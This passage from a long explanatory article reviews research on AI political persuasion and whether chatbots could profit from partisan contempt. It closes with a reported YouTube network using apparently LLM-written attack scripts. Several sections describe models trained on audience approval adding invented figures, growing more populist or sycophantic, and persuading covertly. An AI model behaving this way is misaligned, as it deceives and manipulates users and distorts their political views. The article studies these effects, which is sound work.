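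A contest with human experts suggests the same thing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set LLMs against several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

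The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. When the researchers limited an AI to a debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7. Emotional skill doesn't seem to explain much of the AI's advantage, and human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

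Chatbots become less accurate when they pack in claims. In the *Science* experiment, an automated fact-checker rated 78% of GPT-4o's claims accurate under other prompts but 62% when the prompt asked for facts. The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a co-author, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

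Yet people rarely notice the false claims. In the contest with experts, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). If a chatbot exaggerated how badly a policy would hurt the reader's opponents, the reader probably wouldn't notice.

None of the eight prompts asked for anger or contempt. The researchers also filtered out topics that named individual people, so the chatbots had few people to attack. Parliamentary debates contain plenty of insults, so the debate prompt may have led the chatbots to use some, but the results don't measure their effect separately.

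A message can also be both factual and hostile. A model could spend nine minutes accurately recounting the opposing party's scandals and score very high on checkable claims. The experiment shows that dense information persuades better than storytelling or moral appeals, but not whether friendly or hostile facts work better.

### What went with persuasion before elections

Elections offer more obvious targets for hostility than policies do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants then said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to a chatbot that argued for that candidate than after talking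 to one that argued for the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Increase in people choosing the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

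American voters were the hardest to persuade, at least on the presidential race. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, which divided the parties less, a chatbot raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Participants in all these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and voters outside an experiment could just end the chat.

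Lin and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with more persuasion. They listed 27, some suggested by an AI model and others taken from Hewitt and colleagues' research on campaign ads. Two LLMs scored each conversation 0, 0.5 or 1 for its use of each tactic. Several of the tactics were hostile, including negative name-calling, dwelling on the opponent's faults, and "stimulate anger", which meant using voters' frustration or outrage to influence their choice.

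According to a referee's summary in the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, politeness, factual arguments and personalized replies were associated with more persuasion, while negativity and provoking anger were not. The referee objected that this evidence was only correlational and asked for an experiment that assigned tactics at random.

The objection is serious for anger in particular. Under the American and Canadian prompts, the chatbots were supposed to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". A chatbot that provoked anger departed from its instructions, so the angry conversations were probably few and mild. They can't show what a chatbot would achieve if it tried to enrage people.

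Chatbots also adapt to the person they are talking to, which can make a useful tactic look harmful. Suppose provoking anger adds one point of persuasion with anyone. A chatbot stays calm with open-minded voters, who move five points, and provokes anger only in stubborn ones, who would otherwise move two. The angry conversations average three points and the calm ones five. Provoking anger appears to reduce persuasion, even though it helped every time. Lin and colleagues saw this problem with answering objections, which they left off their list of tactics because its use depends on how much the participant objects.

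The manuscript the referee read covered only the American experiments. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues did randomize one tactic, the use of facts and evidence, by telling some chatbots to argue without them. According to PsyPost, this cut the chatbots' persuasive power by more than half. On vote choice, the loss was clear only for Poilievre, whose support rose by 7.2 points after conversations with facts and by 2.5 points after conversations without them. The chatbots barred from using facts also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and anticipated fewer objections, so the instruction changed more than their use of evidence.

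There was no matching test in which some chatbots had to provoke anger, so the evidence that facts help is much stronger than the evidence that anger doesn't help.

### Tailoring a message to the reader adds little

An AI could also try to exploit spite by choosing its targets. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested a general form of this idea in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They had GPT-4 try to change Americans' minds about immigration (1,862 participants) and about how far teachers should bring politics into the classroom (1,819 participants). Some participants read a generic message. Others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their age, religion, party, ideology and other details. Participants in two other groups had a six-turn conversation with the model.

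Most versions moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. In the far larger *Science* experiment, personalization added only 0.4 points, which is consistent with this result because the smaller experiments could not reliably detect so small a difference.

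Argyle and colleagues found conversation with a chatbot no more persuasive than a single message, while Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41% to 52% more persuasive. Participants in the Hackenburg study typically had longer exchanges with models that could keep adding facts, which may explain the difference.

Neither team tailored messages to people's hostility. Bankert and Zingher found that even strong partisanship is only weakly correlated with hostility, so the details GPT-4 received are a poor guide to it. A chatbot that inferred from a conversation how much a reader despised the other party would have information that Argyle and colleagues' model lacked.

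Argyle and colleagues also asked whether participants saw people who disagreed with them as reasonable and worthy of respect. Participants had moved closer to their opponents' position, but mostly did not respect those opponents any more than before. The exceptions were the conversations about schools, in which GPT-4 often argued for tolerance. Since opinions can evidently change while feelings stay the same, the reverse may also be possible. A chatbot that deepened contempt without changing anyone's position would look harmless in an experiment that measured only opinions on policy.

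### Hostility can protect people from persuasion

Partisan suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to correct the belief in three rounds of conversation.

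Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the other party's sources. The stronger version also showed Republicans a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with Nancy Pelosi, and showed Democrats one of him with Donald Trump.

| | No warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in agreement with the belief (0-to-4 scale) | 1.20 | 0.86 |
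| Participants who abandoned the belief | 34.4% | 22.1% |

The strong warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%), and the weaker one cut it by 23%. Participants who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more, as people tend to do when they feel they are defending their side.

Participants who most distrusted the other party did not react significantly more strongly to the warning than anyone else. Ordinary caution about a biased source could explain participants' resistance just as well as dislike of the other party. The warning left most of ChatGPT's influence intact, and the beliefs it protected were ones that economists consider mistaken.

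The finding still suggests that a chatbot could become less persuasive by sneering at the reader's party, because this reveals its bias without any warning from researchers. A chatbot that sneers at the other party might instead come across as an ally. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test that, because none of their warnings described ChatGPT as biased in favour of the participant's own party.

### The best tactics for opinions are not the best for action

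Facts no longer work better than other means of persuasion when the aim is to get people to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

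In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 participants, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned the models eight strategies, and all of them worked. A model that could combine all the strategies did best, with a gain of 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act came second (21.2), and leading them through a series of small commitments came third (20.6). Presenting facts about the issue came last (16.2), although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions.

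One of the eight, "emotional activation", is the closest thing in these experiments to an appeal to spite. The model described an injustice vividly to arouse empathy and moral outrage. This raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, no more than asking people to make a plan did.

That is still quite different from spite. The petitions asked readers to help children, refugees, trees or animals, and none promised to make a party's supporters suffer. The prompt also mixed outrage with empathy, so the experiment can't show which led people to sign.

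The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but they increased petition signing mainly among existing supporters. Across the eight strategies, there was no detectable relationship between the size of the opinion change and the number of signatures gained. Judging a hostile chatbot by its effect on opinions could therefore lead to a badly wrong estimate of its effect on action.

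A chatbot can persuade people to give more to charity without stirring up hostility. In a later stage of the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues brought in 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by 21 pence.

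Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Such facts tell readers what their own action will accomplish, unlike facts about an issue, which did worst on petitions. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven motives and techniques the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion. The largest difference was in helping them plan how to donate. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings may reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

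A hopeful appeal was clearly enough to get people to give money. But every Claude conversation used the same strategy, so the experiment compares an AI with people, not one motive with another. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to Claude gave no detectably larger share of it. The effects on opinion faded too, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

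### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In all these experiments, people were paid to talk about a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people talk about whatever they like. They built a chatbot app and assigned 3,160 registered voters to different versions. The persuasion was about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

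One version secretly argued against each user's view of the policy whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but at most once per conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, these effects would mean shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

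Part of the difference arose because the covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of users in the covert group had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group had still seen no mention by the end. If those users were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so brief asides probably persuade people less even when they come up.

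Covert persuasion can work better when the subject is certain to come up. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The users' attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and part of the change remained three weeks later.

A company that wanted to slip partisan contempt into everyday conversations would also have few chances to do so. Users in the experiment seemed to raise immigration and abortion even less often than jobs and the economy. But the researchers chose basic income partly because it appeals to people in both parties, and their chatbot always argued against the user. A joke about a party the user already dislikes would meet less resistance and might start a longer conversation about politics, though the experiment gives no direct evidence on this.

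### Would spite work on a chatbot's own side?

Most of these results come from attempts to change the minds of people who disagreed, so we can learn little about spite from them. Suppose a pro-Trump chatbot ridicules Democrats while talking to a Harris supporter. In the utility formula, she gives her own party's payoff a positive weight, a, so harm to Democrats lowers her utility. She gains nothing from the ridicule, however much she despises Republicans. A chatbot can appeal to her spite only by attacking Republicans, which a pro-Trump chatbot has no reason to do.

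Spite is therefore most likely to help a chatbot when it is talking to people who already hold the opinion it promotes. Any gain would have to come from getting them to vote, donate or share something, and the petition experiment suggests that such people are also the easiest to persuade to act.

Lin and colleagues tested something like this in the United States. Each chatbot backed a candidate and tried to persuade that candidate's supporters to vote and the rival's supporters to stay at home. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot raised their stated chance of voting by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Harris one raised theirs by 2.4. More than half the participants had started at or near 100, which left little room for an increase. The attempts to keep the rival's supporters at home had no detectable effect.

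This was the best chance in any of these experiments to see whether spite mobilizes partisans, but the chatbots appealed to civic duty instead and were as positive and respectful with supporters as with everyone else.

*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, contrasts calm, evidence-based chatbots with campaign emails designed to provoke fear and anger. It suggests that the new findings challenge decades of conventional wisdom about emotion. But campaigns send most of those emails to get supporters to donate or vote, whereas the chatbots mostly tried to change opinions. Campaign consultants could be right that emotion gets supporters to act, even if facts are better at winning over opponents.

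None of these trials randomly assigned a chatbot to make its own side enjoy the other side's losses, and none measured whether its most persuasive messages worked best on spiteful people. The trials give good reason to doubt that insults would help a chatbot convert opponents, but they provide no direct evidence either way on whether insults would help it mobilize supporters.

The closest evidence is still Lawall and colleagues' experiment with human-written emails, in which asking people to help defeat the other party raised no more donations than asking them to help their own. A chatbot could have more effect than an email because it can adapt to each reply.

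## What happens when AI is trained to win votes, clicks or approval?

An AI that learns from its audience's reactions will become more hostile if hostile messages win more approval than friendly ones, even if nobody asks it to attack anyone. In the best-known experiment of this kind, two small models wrote slightly more populist campaign speeches after learning from voters played by another AI model, but the experiment didn't measure spite. Research shows that chatbots that flatter their users can make those users' political opinions more extreme, but evidence from Reddit suggests that opinions can become more extreme while hostility falls.

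### How selection can favour hostility

A model writes several drafts of a message, an audience picks the one it prefers, and developers train the model to write more like the winners, then can repeat the process with the new version. A publisher can do much the same by hand by keeping the headlines that draw the most clicks. For the model to become more hostile, hostility only has to appear in some of the drafts and help them win.

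Suppose a share p of the drafts is hostile and the audience compares two drafts at a time. When only one of the two is hostile, it wins with probability q. If the model learns to copy the winners exactly, one round changes the share of hostile drafts to

new share = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

If p starts at 25% and q is 55%, the share rises to 26.9% after one round and about 47% after ten. If q is 45%, it falls to 23.1% after one round and keeps falling. A preference too slight to notice in any single comparison can therefore greatly change a model's style.

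Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training chatbots. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score, and developers train the first model to earn high scores. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in how often it appears is

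change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the trait's original frequency, r is an answer's score, and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. The average of e^(βr) is m₁ among answers with the trait, m₀ among answers without it, and Z among all answers. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they like to hear, but the mathematics applies equally to hostility. If a model almost never writes hostile drafts, p is near zero and training has little to amplify.

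The exponential lets a few very high scores outweigh many low ones. Suppose 20% of a model's drafts are hostile. Three-quarters of these score 20, and the rest go viral and score 90. Friendly drafts always score 50. Hostile drafts average 37.5, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring of two drafts ends up with a hostile one 12% of the time, but keeping the highest-scoring of twenty raises that to 64%. A company that trains only on its highest-scoring posts could make a model hostile even if its audience usually prefers friendly posts.

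### Two models learn from simulated voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this process on sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. They trained two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to simulate an audience of 20 people.

In the election task, the model read a congressional candidate's biography and wrote a one-paragraph speech. It was instructed to make the speech as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. The simulated voters read two speeches, wrote down their thoughts and chose the candidate they would support.

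El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the speech that most voters preferred and the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other speech. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the voters' written thoughts, which could help it learn which parts of a speech had appealed to them. They trained each model for one pass through data based on 1,024 candidates, then had it write speeches for another 1,024.

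GPT-4o then checked the speeches using questions that El and Zou call probes. It used the populism probe to check whether a speech contained charged populist language such as "take back" or "the system is broken", and the disinformation probe to check whether a speech contained any figures missing from the biography. Human annotators agreed with the populism probe's results on 18 of the 20 speeches they checked.

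The table shows the results. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Model and training | Gain | Populist speeches | Speeches with added figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.69% | 5.70% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 points | 30.01% | 6.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 points | 29.87% | 7.23% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.02% | 5.08% |
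| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 points | 24.45% | 6.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.87 points | 24.97% | 6.41% |

El and Zou found that Qwen, trained with rejection fine-tuning, gained 2.4 points in vote share while producing 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Their abstract pairs those increases with a 4.9% gain in vote share, but that gain came from a different model, Llama trained with text feedback.

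The relative increases also sound larger than the absolute ones. The share of Qwen's speeches with populist language rose from 26.69% to 30.01%. That is a relative increase of about 12.5%, but an absolute increase of 3.3 percentage points, or about 33 more speeches per thousand. The share with added figures rose by 1.3 points, or about 13 more speeches per thousand.

Populist language may not have won the extra votes. Llama with text feedback gained twice as much as Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, but its share of populist speeches rose by only 2 points. El and Zou report strong correlations between better performance and worse behaviour in eight of ten combinations of model and probe, but each correlation compares only three versions of a model. Under the simple formula for pairs of drafts, Qwen's increase in populist speeches would require voters to prefer the populist speech in about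 58% of the pairs that contained one. Counting how often populist speeches won would test this more directly.

The rise in populism did recur with a second simulated audience, whose members El and Zou described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist speeches increased by 19.3% on average across the two models and training methods, while speeches with added figures did not change in frequency on average.

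The social media task used likes as the reward. After training with text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts with figures that weren't in the news article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But the same training lowered Llama's share from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou didn't test for hostility in this task, so the results don't show whether training for likes made the posts more contemptuous.

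### Populist language is a loose stand-in for spite

A candidate who promises to "fight for the people" may not be attacking the other party. A speech could also insult the other party at length without using the kind of phrase the populism probe was meant to detect.

One of El and Zou's examples comes closer to partisan hostility. Before training, Qwen or Llama called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the speech opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new wording names an enemy, but it appeals to voters' sense of threat rather than inviting them to enjoy making progressives suffer.

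The simulated voters also had no stated party. El and Zou gave the first audience short character sketches, and the two they print describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Without a party, these voters had no out-party to feel spite toward, so if they showed any partisan feeling, GPT-4o mini must have inferred it from other details.

Adding party labels would create a different problem, because models may portray partisans as stereotypes. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) asked six models how likely they were to endorse 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half the tweets used one of four propaganda techniques: slogans, name-calling, loaded language, or appeals to fear and prejudice. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 5 while playing a typical social media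 user, a left-leaning user or a right-leaning user.

| Persona | Tweets with propaganda techniques | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.10 | 2.92 |
| Left-leaning user | 2.41 | 3.36 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The right-leaning persona rated propaganda tweets the same as other tweets, while the other personas rated propaganda lower. On excerpts from news articles, the differences were much smaller, although the right-leaning persona rated propaganda slightly higher than other text (3.55 against 3.39). Antelmi and colleagues did not match the two sets of tweets by political viewpoint, so the personas may have been responding to a tweet's opinion as well as its technique.

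Training a campaign's speechwriting model on simulated conservatives like these would penalize name-calling less than training it on simulated progressives. But real partisans may not differ in this way. In Fetchenhauer and colleagues' nastiness game, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to harm an opponent.

### Do people reward the same messages?

El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result of 55.9%. El and Zou take this as evidence that gains in simulation carry over to real audiences.

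It is weaker evidence about elections. Shoppers have no opposing side to feel spite toward, and a voter may know enough about a candidate to reject a false or exaggerated claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might penalize invented facts in ways that simulated people don't. Lau and colleagues found that real voters tend to think less of a candidate who attacks, and a simulated audience may not reproduce that reaction.

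*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) later tested training for persuasion on a larger human audience. The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that others had modified to refuse fewer requests. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, which made it willing to write persuasive text, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had changed readers' minds more. 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. The texts were either neutral or written by GPT-4 or one of these versions of Llama.

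Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale. The final stage, the closest to learning from an audience's choices, made no detectable difference. The model may have had little left to learn, because its training pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage. Selection worked better in a *Science* experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that additional training was one of the two strongest ways to make a model more persuasive. Their method included generating several replies and having another model pick the best. Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure hostility or feelings toward the other party.

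AI audiences don't always reward hostility much either. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined 7 million posts on Chirper.ai, a social network whose 32,000 active users were all LLM agents. About 31% of the agents had posted something toxic at least once, and on average they received slightly more likes, views and comments than the rest.

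Their toxicity doesn't seem to explain most of that difference. Among agents that had posted something toxic, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the remaining 20% got far more on their toxic ones. Training a model on average engagement in this network might therefore make it less toxic, while training it on only the most successful posts might make it more toxic. But Hashemi and Macy observed the agents without training them. Hostility toward humans was also a major theme of the toxic posts, so they are weak evidence about hostility between parties.

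### How approval could turn into contempt

Chatbots learn from their users' approval as well as from contests between messages. If users prefer answers that agree with them, a model can become sycophantic. In politics, this may happen even when the model has no information about the user's opinion.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items about policy. In some prompts they described the user as belonging to one of nine American political groups, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", and in others they included the user's opinion. All 13 models shifted toward the position they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved toward a stated opinion, but one, Kimi K2.5, moved against it.

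The answers also became more one-sided. According to a panel of three AI judges, 9% of answers left out one side's facts when the models were given no information about the user, compared with 20% when they were given the user's group and 28% when they were given the user's opinion. Fu and colleagues measured which side an answer favoured but did not measure how it described the other party.

One-sided facts can make people's opinions more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned them or one with no special instructions, while a control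 group talked about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third separated the effects of one-sided facts and simple validation.

Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. A company that trained a chatbot only to be enjoyable might therefore produce one that validates users a lot but changes their opinions little. If the company also trained it to be informative, the chatbot could become a flattering and one-sided source of facts.

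Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This could make flattery more effective, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people resist a chatbot more when they believe it favours the other side.

A chatbot could learn to encourage partisan contempt in the same way. Suppose a Democrat tells it that Republicans are heartless. The chatbot could agree and list the cruellest things Republican politicians have done, or it could accept that a policy does harm but explain why many decent people support it. If users rate the first reply higher, training will favour replies like it. The chatbot may then give such replies to anyone who sounds like a Democrat, and similar replies about Democrats to anyone who sounds like a Republican. The reply could contain only true facts and still convince the user that Republicans are malicious. Levine's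 model implies that this belief could make her more spiteful toward them.

Research on personal conflicts supports part of this account. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* attributes this partly to sycophantic replies being less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Participants still rated these replies as better and more trustworthy.

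A chatbot that left out the other side's perspective might also harden a partisan grievance. But losing interest in an apology is much milder than wanting someone to suffer, and the disputes in this research were between individuals.

### More extreme opinions, less hostility

Evidence from Reddit suggests that a model can reproduce people's politics without their contempt. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum, written before and after the release of ChatGPT. The paper estimated each comment's political slant by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress.

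After the release, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative. The average shift was large enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their own side. But toxicity fell enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile, and hostility also declined.

Wang and colleagues couldn't see which comments people had written with AI, so they estimated this from features such as length and predictable wording. Comments that seemed AI-assisted tended to echo the politics of the post they answered, which reinforced shared views between allies and softened disagreement between opponents. The shift toward more extreme views occurred mainly among less active users, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of AI assistance.

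Comments that seemed to be written without AI also became less toxic. Wang and colleagues think politer AI-assisted comments may have changed the forum's norms. Something else may have made the forum more civil at the same time, although their tests provided little evidence that the 2022 midterm elections or wider trends on Reddit explain the shift in political views.

AI might even moderate opinions. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times*' data editor argues AI tends to move users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgement. This could be consistent with the findings of Rathje, Ye and colleagues, because they told some of their chatbots to validate participants, and an ordinary chatbot may agree less readily.

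Whether training for approval encourages partisan contempt depends largely on whose approval a model learns from. A general-purpose chatbot has to satisfy people with many different political views, some of whom will dislike a reply that insults their party. A campaign or partisan publisher could train a model on the reactions of its own supporters, who have less reason to object to contempt for the other side.

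## Is AI already used to profit from partisan contempt?

Yes, though how much money it makes is mostly unknown. In 2026, journalists traced a network of YouTube channels with tens of millions of views to a business that paid actors to read apparently LLM-written scripts attacking Democrats. In the midterm elections, American political groups also spent about $187 million promoting AI-made ads, many of which ridiculed an opponent. People produce a lot of this material and a large audience watches it, but that isn't evidence that it changed votes or made viewers colder toward the other side.

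### The ghost creators

The news site Semafor reported the best-documented case. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes about a dozen YouTube channels that looked like the work of unconnected amateurs. On each channel, a host talked straight to the camera about the news, most of it bad for Democrats. Two researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, had noticed that the channels shared music and whole phrases. By September 2026, the network had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments on YouTube.

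Tani identified two of the hosts as performers for hire. One called the videos "paid ads" and said the work came through a broker, Casgains, but he didn't know who was paying for them. Casgains began as a student's stock-picking channel on YouTube. Its founder's newer company, Virelox, promised to make clients go viral through "ghost creators", his name for paid hosts who read scripts. A casting call from his companies offered $26 a video.

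The evidence that AI wrote the scripts is circumstantial but fairly strong. Seven accounts used the line "here's the part that should stop you cold", and five opened and closed their videos with the same sentences, though human writers using a template might repeat themselves too. An AI detector rated one channel's video descriptions as entirely AI-generated. The founder had boasted online of launching about two channels a day, mainly with the help of AI. Riddance's researchers think the operators put real people on camera to avoid the labels that YouTube attaches to AI-made videos.

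Most titles combined the name of a Democratic politician, a verb in capital letters, and bad news about the economy, a scandal or alleged corruption. "Socialist Seattle Mayor CRIES As A Beloved Bookstore Closes" drew about 250,000 views. Another was "Mamdani HUMILIATED As Hochul REFUSES To Approve His Ken Griffin Tax", although Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, had backed Mayor Zohran Mamdani's tax. In a third, Mamdani was panicking over hotel closures, but the video made the opposite claim.

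Someone worried about New York's economy would want to know whether the hotels were closing. The mayor's panic adds little unless the viewer would enjoy it. Titles that use an opponent's distress as the main attraction come closer to an appeal to spite than anything in the chatbot experiments did, but they don't prove that the viewers were spiteful. Viewers may blame the mayor for the closures, so vengefulness would explain a click just as well, as would alarm or curiosity.

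The comments don't settle the question either. There was about one for every 500 views. Riddance's researchers think most came from real people, but angry Democrats may have written some of them.

### Money or ideology?

Tani also found an internal dashboard that tracked the channels' performance and labelled several of them "anti-Dem". One channel's audience was 85% American, 80% male and 80% over 55, and the figures for three others were almost the same. An ideological publisher might keep a similar dashboard, and most news organizations study their audiences.

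The business's history is better evidence that it chose its content for profit. The founder started with stock tips, moved on to promoting apps for clients, and turned to politics more recently, when anti-Democratic videos were doing well. One linked channel began by attacking Donald Trump with the same formula, in titles such as "Trump COLLAPSES as Doctors EXPOSE His DEMENTIA Signs". One of its videos got about 129,000 views, but fewer of its later videos became popular, and the channel stopped posting in May. A few weeks later its host appeared on a pro-Trump channel, making daily videos about Democrats' failings. Another host, whose channel mocked the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, told Tani he was a libertarian socialist, but also said the videos expressed his own views.

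Some simple arithmetic shows how a small difference in audience could cause a switch like that. Suppose a channel earns $2 in advertising for every thousand views and has no costs except the host's $26. A video attacking Republicans gets 20,000 views and makes a profit of $14. One attacking Democrats gets 40,000 and makes $54. Doubling the audience almost quadruples the profit, so an operator with no political opinions at all would soon make nothing but the second kind. (The revenue figure is invented. Tani estimates only that a small company with this many viral videos could make tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month.)

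Whether attacks on Democrats or attacks on Trump earn more depends on who is watching. An audience of mostly American men near retirement age is likely to reward attacks on Democrats. Other publishers may also have been competing harder for viewers who wanted attacks on Trump.

The company's founder disputed much of this account in a statement to Semafor. He said the company did not work for campaigns, ideological organizations or paid clients, and used no AI-generated presenters or spam bots. He said it had more than 50 scriptwriters, editors, researchers and hosts, which leaves open whether the writers used AI. He also denied any connection with the pro-Trump channel where the host had reappeared. If that is true, the host may simply have found another job, and his change of sides reflects market demand rather than a decision by this company.

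YouTube then shut down 20 channels, the 13 that Semafor had named and seven related ones, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). The founder now confirmed the reporting but presented himself as a man with a cause who had exposed "hypocritical socialists like Mamdani". He may have sincerely believed in that cause while making money from it. But he also had a reason to prefer that description to "spammer", and ideology doesn't explain the stock tips or the apps.

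YouTube cited spam, not hostility, as its reason. Its policy forbids using automated tools to mass-produce repetitive content with minimal changes, so a publisher who made the same attacks with more varied scripts might not break it.

### AI news channels and invented influencers

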